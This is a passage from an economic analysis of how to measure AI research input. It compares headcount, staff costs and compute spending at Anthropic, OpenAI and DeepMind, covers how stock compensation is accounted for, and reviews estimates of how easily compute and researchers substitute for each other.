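They also need an outside wage. In the series that Bloom and colleagues used, the average income of American graduates was $92,898 in 2015, after growing by 3.3% a year for two decades. If it grew by 3.1% a year after that, it would be about $126,000 in 2025 and $130,000 in 2026. These are extrapolations, but if both were too high or both too low by 10%, the levels below would change by about 10% and the growth rates would stay the same.

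### The measures side by side

The table shows everything at an annual rate. Headcounts are estimates for the middle of each period, assuming steady growth since 2024. The labour share is the whole company's staff costs as a fraction of its combined staff and computing costs.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth between them | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,200 | 3,240 | 2.7× | 4,680 |
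| Staff bill | $1.08bn | $6.30bn | 5.9× | $6.80bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $4.67bn | $17.9bn | 3.8× | $39.5bn |
| Labour share | 19% | 26% | 1.4× | 15% |
| Own average pay | $0.89m | $1.95m | 2.2× | $1.45m |
| Outside wage | $126,000 | $130,000 | 1.03× | $130,000 |
| Staff bill ÷ own pay | 1,200 | 3,240 | 2.7× | 4,680 |
| Staff bill ÷ outside wage | 8,540 | 48,500 | 5.7× | 52,300 |
| Total ÷ own pay | 6,430 | 12,400 | 1.9× | 31,900 |
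| Total ÷ outside wage | 45,600 | 186,000 | 4.1× | 356,000 |

Anthropic's research input grew by a factor of 1.9, 2.7, 4.1 or 5.7 in one year, depending on the measure. The lowest figure is for total spending divided by the company's own average pay. That pay more than doubled, so a dollar of computing spending equaled less than half as many people as before.

Between the two half-years, total spending divided by the outside wage rose 4.1-fold. This rise is the product of a 2.7-fold increase in headcount, a 2.1-fold increase in pay relative to the outside wage, and a factor of 0.72 from the higher labour share. Wage-deflated spending therefore outgrew headcount mainly because pay rose relative to the outside wage.

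A few months later, computing was the main reason headcount and wage-deflated spending diverged. Between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, Anthropic's staff bill rose by only 8% at an annual rate, while its computing costs rose 2.2-fold. Total spending divided by the outside wage nearly doubled, even though average pay seems to have fallen by a quarter. Both things that can separate the two measures, a pay boom and a shift towards computing, happened at Anthropic within about 18 months.

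These differences are large enough to change conclusions about the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates yearly efficiency growth of 0.92 log points. If research input across the field had grown as fast as Anthropic's, that estimate would imply a return of 0.93 using headcount, 0.65 using total spending divided by the outside wage, and 1.40 using total spending divided by Anthropic's own pay. One company's growth is a poor proxy for the field's, but the example shows that the choice of input measure alone can more than double the estimated return.

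The estimated headcounts are the least reliable numbers in the table, but average pay would have risen even if Anthropic had kept only 940 employees through the first half of 2025 and had already had all 5,300 in the first half of 2026. In that case, it would have gone from $1.14 million to $1.19 million. Any realistic headcounts between those extremes imply a bigger increase.

### What 52,300 researchers means

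Kabir calculates from Anthropic's third-quarter staff bill and its headcount at the end of September that the average employee cost $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Using the estimated mid-quarter headcount instead gives $1.45 million a year. Either way, the average employee costs as much as 10 or 11 graduates, so dividing the staff bill by the outside wage gives more than 50,000 "researchers" at a company with about 5,000 employees.

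Anthropic's spending on staff would be enough to pay 52,300 Americans the average graduate income. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's employees do as much research as 52,300 graduates would. Nor does it mean that other industries have lost 52,300 graduates, because Anthropic has hired only about a tenth as many people.

If pay reflects ability, some of the gap could be real research input, but pay rose too fast for ability to explain all of it. A rough quality-adjusted headcount would value each employee at the average pay of early 2025, when an employee cost as much as 7.1 graduates. If the mix of staff stayed the same, input measured this way rises from 8,540 to 23,000 in a year. Dividing the actual staff bill by the outside wage gives 48,500. The difference of 25,500 would be real research input only if the average employee had become twice as productive relative to other graduates.

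EconoTimes reports that Anthropic linked the increase in pay costs to headcount growth, but hiring alone would account for only about a third of the increase. If average pay had stayed at its early 2025 level, hiring would have raised the half-year staff bill from $538 million to about $1.45 billion.

Dividing total spending by the outside wage gives the equivalent of 356,000 workers in the third quarter, or 76 for each employee. Most of this number comes from spending on computers. It would be a reasonable measure of how much of graduates' time Anthropic's spending could have bought, but not of how many people's work the computers replaced.

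### How share awards enter the staff bill

More than half of Anthropic's staff bill is stock-based compensation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and an adjusted operating profit of $2.463 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based compensation and about $2 billion of charitable contributions, so stock-based compensation must have been about $1.0 billion, or 60% of the $1.7 billion staff bill.

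US accounting rules generally require a company to value a share award on the day it grants the award, then record that value as an expense over the period the employee must work to earn it. The company uses a pricing formula to estimate the value of options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the share price later rises, the recorded expense for awards settled in shares stays the same.

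This makes the staff bill very sensitive to hiring dates when a company's value is rising fast. According to Sacra, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. The share price rose by a smaller factor than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares in between. If the share price rose tenfold, from $5 to $50, a researcher granted 40,000 shares over four years before the rise would add $50,000 a year to the staff bill, and an equally good researcher granted the same number after it would add $500,000. Dividing by an outside wage of $130,000 would count their shares as 0.4 and 3.8 researchers.

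In practice, a company whose shares have risen tenfold would probably give new recruits fewer of them. If it gave the second researcher 4,000 shares, each researcher's grant would cost $50,000 a year in the accounts, but the first researcher's shares would still be worth ten times as much.

Anthropic's share awards are currently worth far more than their recorded cost. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) reports that about 1.03 billion shares were due to staff under restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once an employee meets certain conditions. At the prices in the filing, those shares were worth $72 billion to $80 billion, or about $14 million per employee. That equals 18 to 20 years of stock-based compensation at the third-quarter rate.

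If employees earn those shares evenly over four years, they will receive $18 billion to $20 billion worth a year at these prices. Adding cash pay brings staff costs to between $21 billion and $23 billion, roughly three times the recorded figure. This raises the effective number of researchers from 52,300 to between 159,000 and 175,000, although the amount of research done is the same whichever way the shares are valued. The calculation doesn't include options on another 1.77 billion shares.

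The value of employees' shares on the grant date is closer to what Anthropic agreed to pay. Their current value is closer to what a rival would have to offer to replace the shares an employee gives up by leaving, as in some of Meta's 2025 offers. An analyst measuring how much research Anthropic does has little reason to prefer either value.

### Awards that wait for a listing

Many private companies grant share units that employees keep only if they stay long enough and the company also lists its shares or is sold. Under US accounting rules, a company records no expense for these awards while a listing is uncertain, and in practice it waits until the listing happens. It then records the expense for all the work employees have already done towards the awards.

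Suppose a startup has 1,000 employees, pays them $300 million a year in cash, and grants them units worth $1 billion in total for four years' work. It goes public at the end of the third year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cash pay | $300m | $300m | $300m | $300m |
| Recorded stock expense | $0 | $0 | $750m | $250m |
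| Recorded staff bill ÷ $100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 10,500 | 5,500 |
| Staff bill with stock spread evenly ÷ $100,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |

Measured research input more than triples in the year of the listing and then falls by almost half, even though the same people are doing the same work throughout.

Anthropic was already recording about $1 billion of stock-based compensation a quarter before it listed, so much of its stock pay can't have depended on a listing. Any awards that did depend on one would add a large one-off expense to the fourth quarter of 2026. Anyone comparing that quarter with earlier ones would need to remove this expense or spread it over the years in which employees did the work.

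Bot Mutiny lists a further 47 million units that Anthropic granted within about six weeks after September 30. They were worth $3.3 billion to $3.7 billion at the filing's prices, about twice the staff bill for the third quarter. Because the expense is spread over several years, only a small part would appear in the next quarter's accounts.

### Share sales and matched donations

In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra. If outside investors buy employees' shares at a fair price, the company generally records none of the money as pay, because the employees are selling shares they already own. Employees could therefore have received almost twice Anthropic's staff bill for the first half of 2026 without adding to that bill.

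If the company or an existing investor buys employees' shares for more than they are worth, the excess normally counts as pay. This can easily happen at a private company, because employees usually hold ordinary shares, which accountants often value below the preferred shares that investors buy. If employees sold shares for $5.5 billion that were worth 10% less, the company would record an extra $550 million of pay, about 17% of Anthropic's staff bill for the half-year. Some of it would be for former employees.

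Anthropic also matches employees' donations to charity. It recorded $2 billion for this in the third quarter, more than its entire $1.7 billion staff bill, so the $2 billion must appear elsewhere in the accounts. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes it as a cost to shareholders. It could reasonably be counted as a form of pay too, because an employee who plans to give away most of their shares may choose Anthropic over a rival that doesn't match donations.

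Adding the matched donations would raise the staff bill from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion and the effective number of researchers from 52,300 to about 114,000. If employees donated less the following quarter, measured input could fall by half, though headcount would not change in either quarter.

Stock-based compensation doesn't closely follow headcount even without these items. In the second quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was about $1.2 billion higher than its ordinary operating profit, so stock-based compensation was at most that amount. It was about $1.0 billion in the third quarter, when the company almost certainly had more staff.

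A much larger accounting charge, unrelated to staff, accounted for $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. It came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which are loans and other investments that can turn into shares. The charge grew because Anthropic became more valuable. Estimating spending by adding the net loss to the quarter's $17.0 billion of revenue would give $40.2 billion, more than twice the actual operating expenses.

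### Staff who do other work and computers that serve customers

The accounts cover the whole company, and many of the people Anthropic hired in 2025 and 2026 probably work in sales, customer support, law or administration. If researchers' share of staff stayed constant, headcount would overstate the number of researchers but not their growth. However, revenue grew 14-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so the commercial side may well have grown faster than research. If researchers fell from 60% to 45% of staff while total headcount grew 2.7-fold, the number of researchers would have only doubled.

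Researchers probably also earn more than other employees, so company-wide average pay would be too low a deflator for research spending. If researchers earned $2 million a year and everyone else earned $900,000, dividing the research budget by the company's average of $1.45 million would overstate the number of researchers it could hire by 38%.

The problem is worse for computing, because serving customers uses the same kind of chips as research. Anthropic says its spending commitments support research, model development, customer demand and its own use of Claude. Even the spending on model development covers both experiments and training the models that the company releases.

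If serving customers took 20% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2025, and that part then grew as fast as revenue, it would have reached $6.5 billion by the first half of 2026. Other computing costs would have grown only 1.3-fold, from $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion, although the total grew 3.8-fold. If serving costs instead grew half as much as revenue, which is plausible because models tend to become cheaper to run, other computing costs would have grown about threefold. Without knowing the split, it is impossible to say whether Anthropic's research computing grew faster or slower than its staff.

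The price of computing power changed too. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that short-term contracts accounted for $5 billion of costs in the third quarter. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), and computing power costs significantly more at short notice. If the same capacity would have cost $3 billion under long-term contracts, the other $2 billion reflects a higher price rather than more computing. Annualizing that $2 billion and dividing it by the outside wage gives about 61,500 researchers, more than dividing the whole staff bill by the same wage gives.

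Some contracts also require Anthropic to pay for capacity that it doesn't use, so wage-deflated spending would count idle chips as research input. The measure could also understate research input, because Anthropic plans to build some of its own data centres. Company accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years, so a switch from renting to owning could make research input appear to fall in the first year, even if researchers had more computing power.

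The labour share will probably keep falling. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is 1.8 times its annualised third-quarter computing costs. Unless staff costs grow at least as fast, total spending divided by the outside wage will continue to grow faster than staff costs divided by the same wage.

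### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its largest supplier of computing power.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that stock-based compensation at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee, for a workforce of about 4,000. This implies about $6 billion in total, or 18% of the company's costs. Anthropic's stock-based compensation in the third quarter of 2026 was about $0.8 million per employee, annualized and based on its headcount at the end of September.

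| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | About 4,000 | About 5,300 |
| Stock-based compensation per employee | $1.5m | $0.8m |
| Stock-based compensation ÷ outside wage | 47,600 | 31,700 |
| All operating costs | $34bn | $70bn |
| All operating costs ÷ outside wage | 270,000 | 538,000 |
| Effective number of researchers per employee | 67 | 102 |

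OpenAI appears to have had 50% more researchers than Anthropic when measured by stock pay alone, although it had fewer employees. Anthropic appears to have had twice as many as OpenAI when measured by total costs. Neither comparison is strong evidence of which company did more research. OpenAI's higher stock pay could reflect better staff, more competition from Meta or when it granted the shares. Anthropic's total comes from a later period and includes the donations to charity and the expensive short-term computing.

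The totals also depend on how each company pays its suppliers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Google is an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power. If an investor sells computing power cheaply in return for a larger stake, the laboratory's recorded spending will be too low. It will be too high if the laboratory pays above the market price to a supplier that has given it favourable investment terms.

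OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion, almost three times its operating loss of $20.9 billion. As at Anthropic, most of the difference came from the rising value of financial instruments that can convert into shares.

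## Wages and headcount in a study of four AI labs, 2014–2024

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial accounts only became public in 2026, so anyone studying the previous decade has to piece together pay and staff numbers from other sources. Whitfill and Wu (2025) did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They needed separate figures for headcount and pay to study how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other.

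If AI systems learn to do AI researchers' work, laboratories could soon have far more research labour without more chips. If extra labour can make up for scarce chips, progress could keep accelerating as long as the exponent λ is larger than β, meaning that the return to research is above one. If it can't, the supply of chips limits progress, and acceleration would require discoveries to get easier as the technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

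### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory increases its computing power per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If σ is 2 and relative pay doubles, the laboratory uses four times as much computing power per employee, and its spending on computing doubles relative to its spending on staff. If σ is 0.5, the same change leads it to use only 1.4 times as much per employee, and its relative spending on computing falls by 29%. Cheaper computing therefore lowers the labour share when σ is above one.

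Let K be experimental compute, L headcount, w pay and p the price of computing power. A laboratory that minimises its costs spends until the last dollar on staff adds as much research as the last dollar on computing. With a constant elasticity, this gives

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope of this line. They gave each company its own constant, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time.

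Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. If training a leading model takes ten times as much compute as before, each such experiment also takes ten times as much. With T as training compute, the equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

### Where the pay and headcount figures came from

The headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and are also used in a 2026 index of AI research effort. Like Anthropic's own staff totals, they include operations and product staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' share of staff stayed constant, which is doubtful for OpenAI after it launched ChatGPT and had to build a commercial business.

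The best pay data come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind for 2014–2023 and OpenAI for 2016–2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu divided total spending on staff by headcount to get average pay. For the other years and companies, they estimated the pay of a level III scientific researcher from job postings, news reports and pay sites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi. They used salary, not total pay, and assumed that salary was 40% of the total. A company that spent $500,000 per employee would have an average salary of $200,000.

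The compute figures are even rougher. Whitfill and Wu took training compute from the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models and assumed that experimental compute was always a third of it, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's 2024 spending. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

Experimental compute is assumed to be a fixed fraction of training compute, so controlling for training compute in the second version leaves only headcount to explain. This makes the estimate unusually dependent on the labour data. It effectively shows whether a company employed fewer people than its training compute would predict when its relative pay was high.

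### Two opposite answers

The first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, so computing power and researchers can easily replace each other. The second gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The table shows both results and the checks on them, with standard errors in brackets.

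| Sample or method | First version | Second version | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) | 27 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) | 16 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) | 23 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) | 11 |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) | 27 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) | 27 |

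Each observation is one company in one year. The periods that Whitfill and Wu list for the four companies add up to only 25 company-years. When they allowed for guesswork in the data, the standard errors of the main results roughly doubled, to 0.66 and 0.42.

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true of the second version, but not entirely of the first. Adjusting the compute price for better algorithms, which let researchers do more with the same chips, makes the effective price of computing fall faster and lowers the first version's elasticity from above one to 0.89. Its estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below one.

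Whitfill and Wu don't know which version is correct, although they note that if the first were right, controlling for training compute should not have changed its estimate. They also warn that the data are unreliable and cover only four companies, and that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up training over time. The second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of experimental to training compute changed.

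### What missing equity does to the estimate

Whitfill and Wu say it doesn't matter whether they use salary or total pay if the ratio between them is constant. But OpenAI's figures switch from total staff spending in its nonprofit years to salaries later, so for OpenAI the 40% has to be roughly right in the later years, not just constant.

A 40% salary share was probably much too high by 2025, the year after the study ends. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the company's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff and spent £258 million on them, mostly on salaries and share awards. If salary were 40% of that, the average salary would be about £940,000. An average of £310,000 is more plausible, but would be only 13% of the spending. Total pay would then have grown three times as much as the study's method implies.

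The following illustrative table uses invented numbers, chosen so that the first row matches the study's main estimate. Each of the other rows corrects an error in the first.

| What the data missed | Experimental compute per unit of labour | Pay relative to compute price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000× | 14.5× | 2.6 |
| Equity that made pay grow three times more | 1,000× | 43.5× | 1.8 |
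| A halving of researchers' share of staff | 2,000× | 14.5× | 2.8 |
| A doubling of average ability | 500× | 7.25× | 3.1 |
| A halving of average ability | 2,000× | 29× | 2.3 |
| The extra equity and a tripling of average ability | 333× | 14.5× | 2.2 |

The elasticity in each row is the logarithm of the first ratio divided by the logarithm of the second. Counting the missing equity lowers the elasticity because companies responded to a larger rise in relative pay than was measured. But pay would need to have grown 69 times more than measured to bring the elasticity down to one. Omitting equity could therefore make the first estimate much too high, but correcting for this alone is very unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

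The error also affects only some of the data. DeepMind's accounts include stock-based compensation, and the estimate for DeepMind alone is still 2.30. The second version is less sensitive to the error, because multiplying a slope of about zero leaves it at about zero. If the missing equity grew in step with training compute, the control for training compute would absorb it.

In their last check, Whitfill and Wu use the local wages of skilled workers as an instrument, keeping only the part of the change in relative pay that those wages predict. This removes random errors in the laboratories' own pay figures, but not errors that grow over time, as local wages do. The error from missing equity probably grows this way.

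Errors in headcount have a different effect where pay comes from company accounts. If PitchBook's count for one year is twice the true number, both compute per person and average pay will be half their true values. Because the two errors move together, they pull the estimated slope towards one. They can't explain why the two versions disagree, since they would bring the estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 closer together.

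### Treating all staff as alike

Whitfill and Wu list their assumption of uniform labour among the study's limitations. In the illustration, a change in average ability matters less than missing equity to whether the elasticity of 2.6 is too high. A fall in ability raises compute and pay per unit of labour by the same factor, so ability would have to fall about 11-fold to lower the elasticity to 1.8, and no fall could lower it below one.

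The last row of the table assumes that the extra equity paid for better researchers. In that case, pay for a fixed amount of ability grew no faster than in the original data, and the elasticity is 2.2 instead of 1.8. Correcting pay but not quality would then overstate the effect of the missing equity.

The assumption matters more for forecasts about AI, because the estimate describes what happens when laboratories hire more people like their average employee. AI systems might think faster or choose experiments better than that employee. One researcher who can tell which experiments are worth running might make up for a shortage of chips, even if ten ordinary researchers may not.

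### DeepMind's staff costs

DeepMind's British accounts are the longest public record of what a leading AI laboratory spends on staff. The accounts don't give a headcount, so the total is a better measure of spending than of pay per person. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and charge it for the cost.

The figures for 2016 to 2019 come from press reports on DeepMind's accounts: Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* for 2016, Business Insider for 2017, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2018 and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* for 2019. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and the 2023 figure comes from the 2024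 edition. The last column shows the costs divided by an outside wage that grows 3.1% a year, the rate used above for American graduates, with 2016 set to 1.

| Year | Staff and related costs | Rough headcount | Cost per person | Costs ÷ outside wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £104.7m | 350 | £299,000 | 1.0 |
| 2017 | £200m | 700 | £286,000 | 1.9 |
| 2018 | £398m | 838 | £475,000 | 3.6 |
| 2019 | £468m | 1,000 | £468,000 | 4.1 |
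| 2021 | £969.4m | – | – | 7.9 |
| 2022 | £594.5m | – | – | 4.7 |
| 2023 | £826.2m | – | – | 6.4 |
| 2024 | £1,011.9m | – | – | 7.6 |

Between 2016 and 2019, cost per person rose by about 57%, or 16% a year, while the outside wage rose by less than 10%. The headcounts are rough. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in late 2017 that staff numbers had doubled to 700 in a year, which implies about 350 a year earlier. Using the average of those two figures, about 525, would raise the 2017 cost per person from £286,000 to £381,000.

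The figure of 838 is a LinkedIn count that eFinancialCareers compared with the 2018 costs after that year had ended. Dividing the 2019 costs by the same count gives £558,000 per person, 19% more than the table shows. Besides pay, the cost line includes pensions and travel, according to Business Insider, and office hardware and software, according to Quartz.

After 2019, DeepMind's accounts are a poor guide to the amount of research it did, even over a few years. Staff costs fell by 39% in 2022, which DeepMind attributes partly to lower stock-based compensation, and then rose by 39% in 2023. Dividing these costs by an outside wage would therefore show research input falling by about two-fifths in 2022 and recovering most of the loss in 2023, but DeepMind's headcount is very unlikely to have changed that way.

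Whether research input grew can depend on the years chosen. From 2021 to 2024, staff costs rose by 4%, less than the outside wage, so wage-deflated spending on staff fell by about 5%. From 2022 to 2024, wage-deflated spending on staff rose by 60%.

DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group, may also distort that year's pay estimate. According to DeepMind's accounts, the merger had no impact on the British company's operations. If PitchBook's headcount included the combined group while the staff costs covered only the British company, dividing staff costs by headcount would make average pay look far too low.

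DeepMind's pay per person almost certainly grew faster than the outside wage between 2016 and 2024. Its staff costs rose 9.7-fold, while the outside wage rose about 1.28-fold. If cost per person had only kept pace with the outside wage, DeepMind would have needed about 2,650 British staff by 2024. FutureSearch forecasts roughly 1,000 to 2,000 for 2026, though the forecast is automated and is weak evidence. Applying that range to 2024 gives a cost of £506,000 to £1.01 million per person, which implies growth of 7% to 16% a year since 2016. Even the lower rate is about twice the growth of the outside wage.

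## The 2026 index of AI research effort: adding people and compute

Whitfill and Wu could not establish how easily computing power replaces researchers, so economists still have no agreed formula for combining the two into one measure of research input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and his colleagues measure the growth of research input without that formula. They average the growth rates of human researchers, experimental compute, and the compute that runs AI systems doing research work, weighting each by its share of research spending.

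### Why the weights are spending shares

Let L be the number of researchers, E experimental compute and K the compute that runs AI researchers. Research input, R, depends on all three, and we assume that doubling all three doubles R. This assumption is harmless because R has no natural unit and the exponent λ already allows for diminishing returns to research as a whole.

The growth rate of R depends on how strongly R responds to each input. If 1% more researchers would raise R by 0.3%, the elasticity of R with respect to L is 0.3. Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, but one can infer them from a laboratory's budget if the laboratory buys its research as cheaply as possible.

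As in Whitfill and Wu's model, such a laboratory spends so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research, m. If the last dollar spent on chips added more than the last dollar spent on pay, the laboratory could get more research for the same total by moving money from pay to chips. One more unit of an input with price p therefore adds m × p of research. If the laboratory uses X units of that input, it spends p × X on it, and using 1% more adds 1% of m × p × X.

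Now suppose the laboratory buys 1% more of everything. R rises by 1%, and the separate contributions add up to 1% of m times total spending, so R must equal m times total spending. The percentage rise in R from 1% more of a single input is then that input's share of spending. Writing s for each share gives

growth of R = s_L × growth of L + s_E × growth of E + s_K × growth of K

A laboratory that spends 30% of its research budget on staff and hires 10% more people would increase its research input by about 3%.

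There is a second way to reach the same number. Total spending is the sum of each input's price times its quantity, so its growth splits into a share-weighted average of price growth and a share-weighted average of quantity growth. The quantity part is the growth of R, which means that

growth of R = growth of research spending − growth of an input price index

Dividing spending by a price can therefore measure research input correctly, but only if the price covers every input, as the NIH's index does for biomedical research.

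### The error from dividing by a wage alone

Dividing total spending by researchers' own pay treats compute as if its price had risen as fast as their pay. Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows the size of the error:

growth of R − growth of (spending ÷ own pay) = (1 − s_L) × (growth of pay − growth of compute's price)

The error is small if most of the spending goes to staff or if the prices of other inputs rise as fast as pay. Neither is true in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 45% a year since 2023, before adjusting for inflation, so the price of a given amount of performance has fallen by about 31% a year.

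The price of computing performance has fallen very unevenly. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. These figures also use purchase prices, but many AI companies rent their chips, and rents can rise even when new chips are getting better. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rental price of Nvidia's older H100 chip rose 40% as AI companies rushed to secure capacity in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf deflator fits AI research, and they ask companies to build their own and publish it alongside their research spending.

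### A laboratory that spends 30% of its budget on staff

Suppose a laboratory has a research budget of $1 billion and spends 30% of it on staff and the rest on compute. Over the next year it doubles its staff and raises their pay by half. It also buys 3.3 times as much compute, and the price of compute falls by a quarter.

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 | 600 | 2× |
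| Average pay | $1m | $1.5m | 1.5× |
| Staff bill | $300m | $900m | 3× |
| Units of compute | 700 | 2,310 | 3.3× |
| Price per unit | $1m | $0.75m | 0.75× |
| Compute bill | $700m | $1,733m | 2.48× |
| Total research spending | $1,000m | $2,633m | 2.63× |

With these weights, research input grows by a factor of 2^0.3 × 3.3^0.7, or 2.84. Deflating spending by the price index gives nearly the same answer. Input prices change by a factor of 1.5^0.3 × 0.75^0.7, or 0.923, and dividing the 2.63-fold growth in spending by this gives 2.85. The results differ slightly because the formulas are exact only for small changes, and the labour share rises from 30% to 34% during the year.

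Headcount grows only 2-fold because it leaves out compute. Total spending divided by the laboratory's own average pay grows 1.76-fold. The laboratory has twice as many people and 3.3 times as much compute, so its research input must have at least doubled, and 1.76 is too low however people and compute are weighted.

Deflating spending by an outside wage that rises by 4% gives 2.53, which is much closer to 2.84, but only because two errors partly cancel out. Researchers' pay rises far more than the outside wage, so their raise counts as extra research. Compute gets cheaper while the outside wage rises, so much of the extra compute isn't counted. If researchers' pay had also risen by 4%, only the second error would remain, and the result would be 2.27.

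### Earlier estimates that counted authors

Before 2026, estimates of research productivity in AI and other software often measured effort by counting authors or contributors. Tamay Besiroglu did this in 2020, as did Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho in their 2024 survey of methods. Such counts are public and cover a whole field, unlike staff numbers from a few companies, but they leave out compute.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, measured people and compute separately. They collected the computing costs and performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. To estimate the ability of each model's authors, they trained a neural network on the publication records of machine-learning researchers. Its estimates explained 60% to 80% of the variation in important publication outcomes, compared with less than 20% for standard linear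 models. Because these ability estimates are based on publication records, they mix research input with output, as a count of papers does.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that a competitive laboratory using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where equipment usually accounted for 3% to 20% of spending. They also cite evidence that the compute used for milestone AI models doubled about every six months.

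Growth that fast matters even when compute's share of spending is small. Suppose the number of authors in a field grows by 30% a year, compute grows fourfold, and compute accounts for a fifth of spending. Input then grows 1.63-fold a year by the spending-weighted index, but 1.3-fold by a count of authors. In log terms, the index grows nearly twice as fast, so an author count would overstate the return to research by a factor of nearly two.

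### What AI companies spend on people and compute

The index requires data on how companies divide their research budgets, which few publish. Epoch AI has assembled figures for three companies. Two, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures for the third, Anthropic, are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025.

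| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1bn | $142m | $183m |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7bn | $38m | $9m |
| Staff | $2.9bn, including other costs | $48m | $72m |
| Other costs | – | $86m | $48m |
| Staff as a share of staff and research compute | At most 41% | 25% | 28% |

Anthropic's true share was probably well below 41%, since its later filing implies that it spent only about $0.54 billion on staff in the first half of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

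Research compute includes the final training runs of released models, but the index does not count these runs as experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that they took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They estimated the compute needed to train each released model, converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and compared the total with the company's spending. MiniMax's figure is shaky because much of it comes from a single video model whose training compute is uncertain. Without its video models, the company's share would be about 12%.

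Excluding the final training runs raises the labour share to about 30% at MiniMax and 31% at Z.ai, so the 30% in the example is realistic for companies like these. Both figures still count all staff pay as researchers' pay. If only half of MiniMax's staff bill went to researchers, the researchers' share would be 18%.

The OpenAI figure also depends on an accounting guess. Press reports put the company's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research part spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research part to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion.

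### How fast each input has grown

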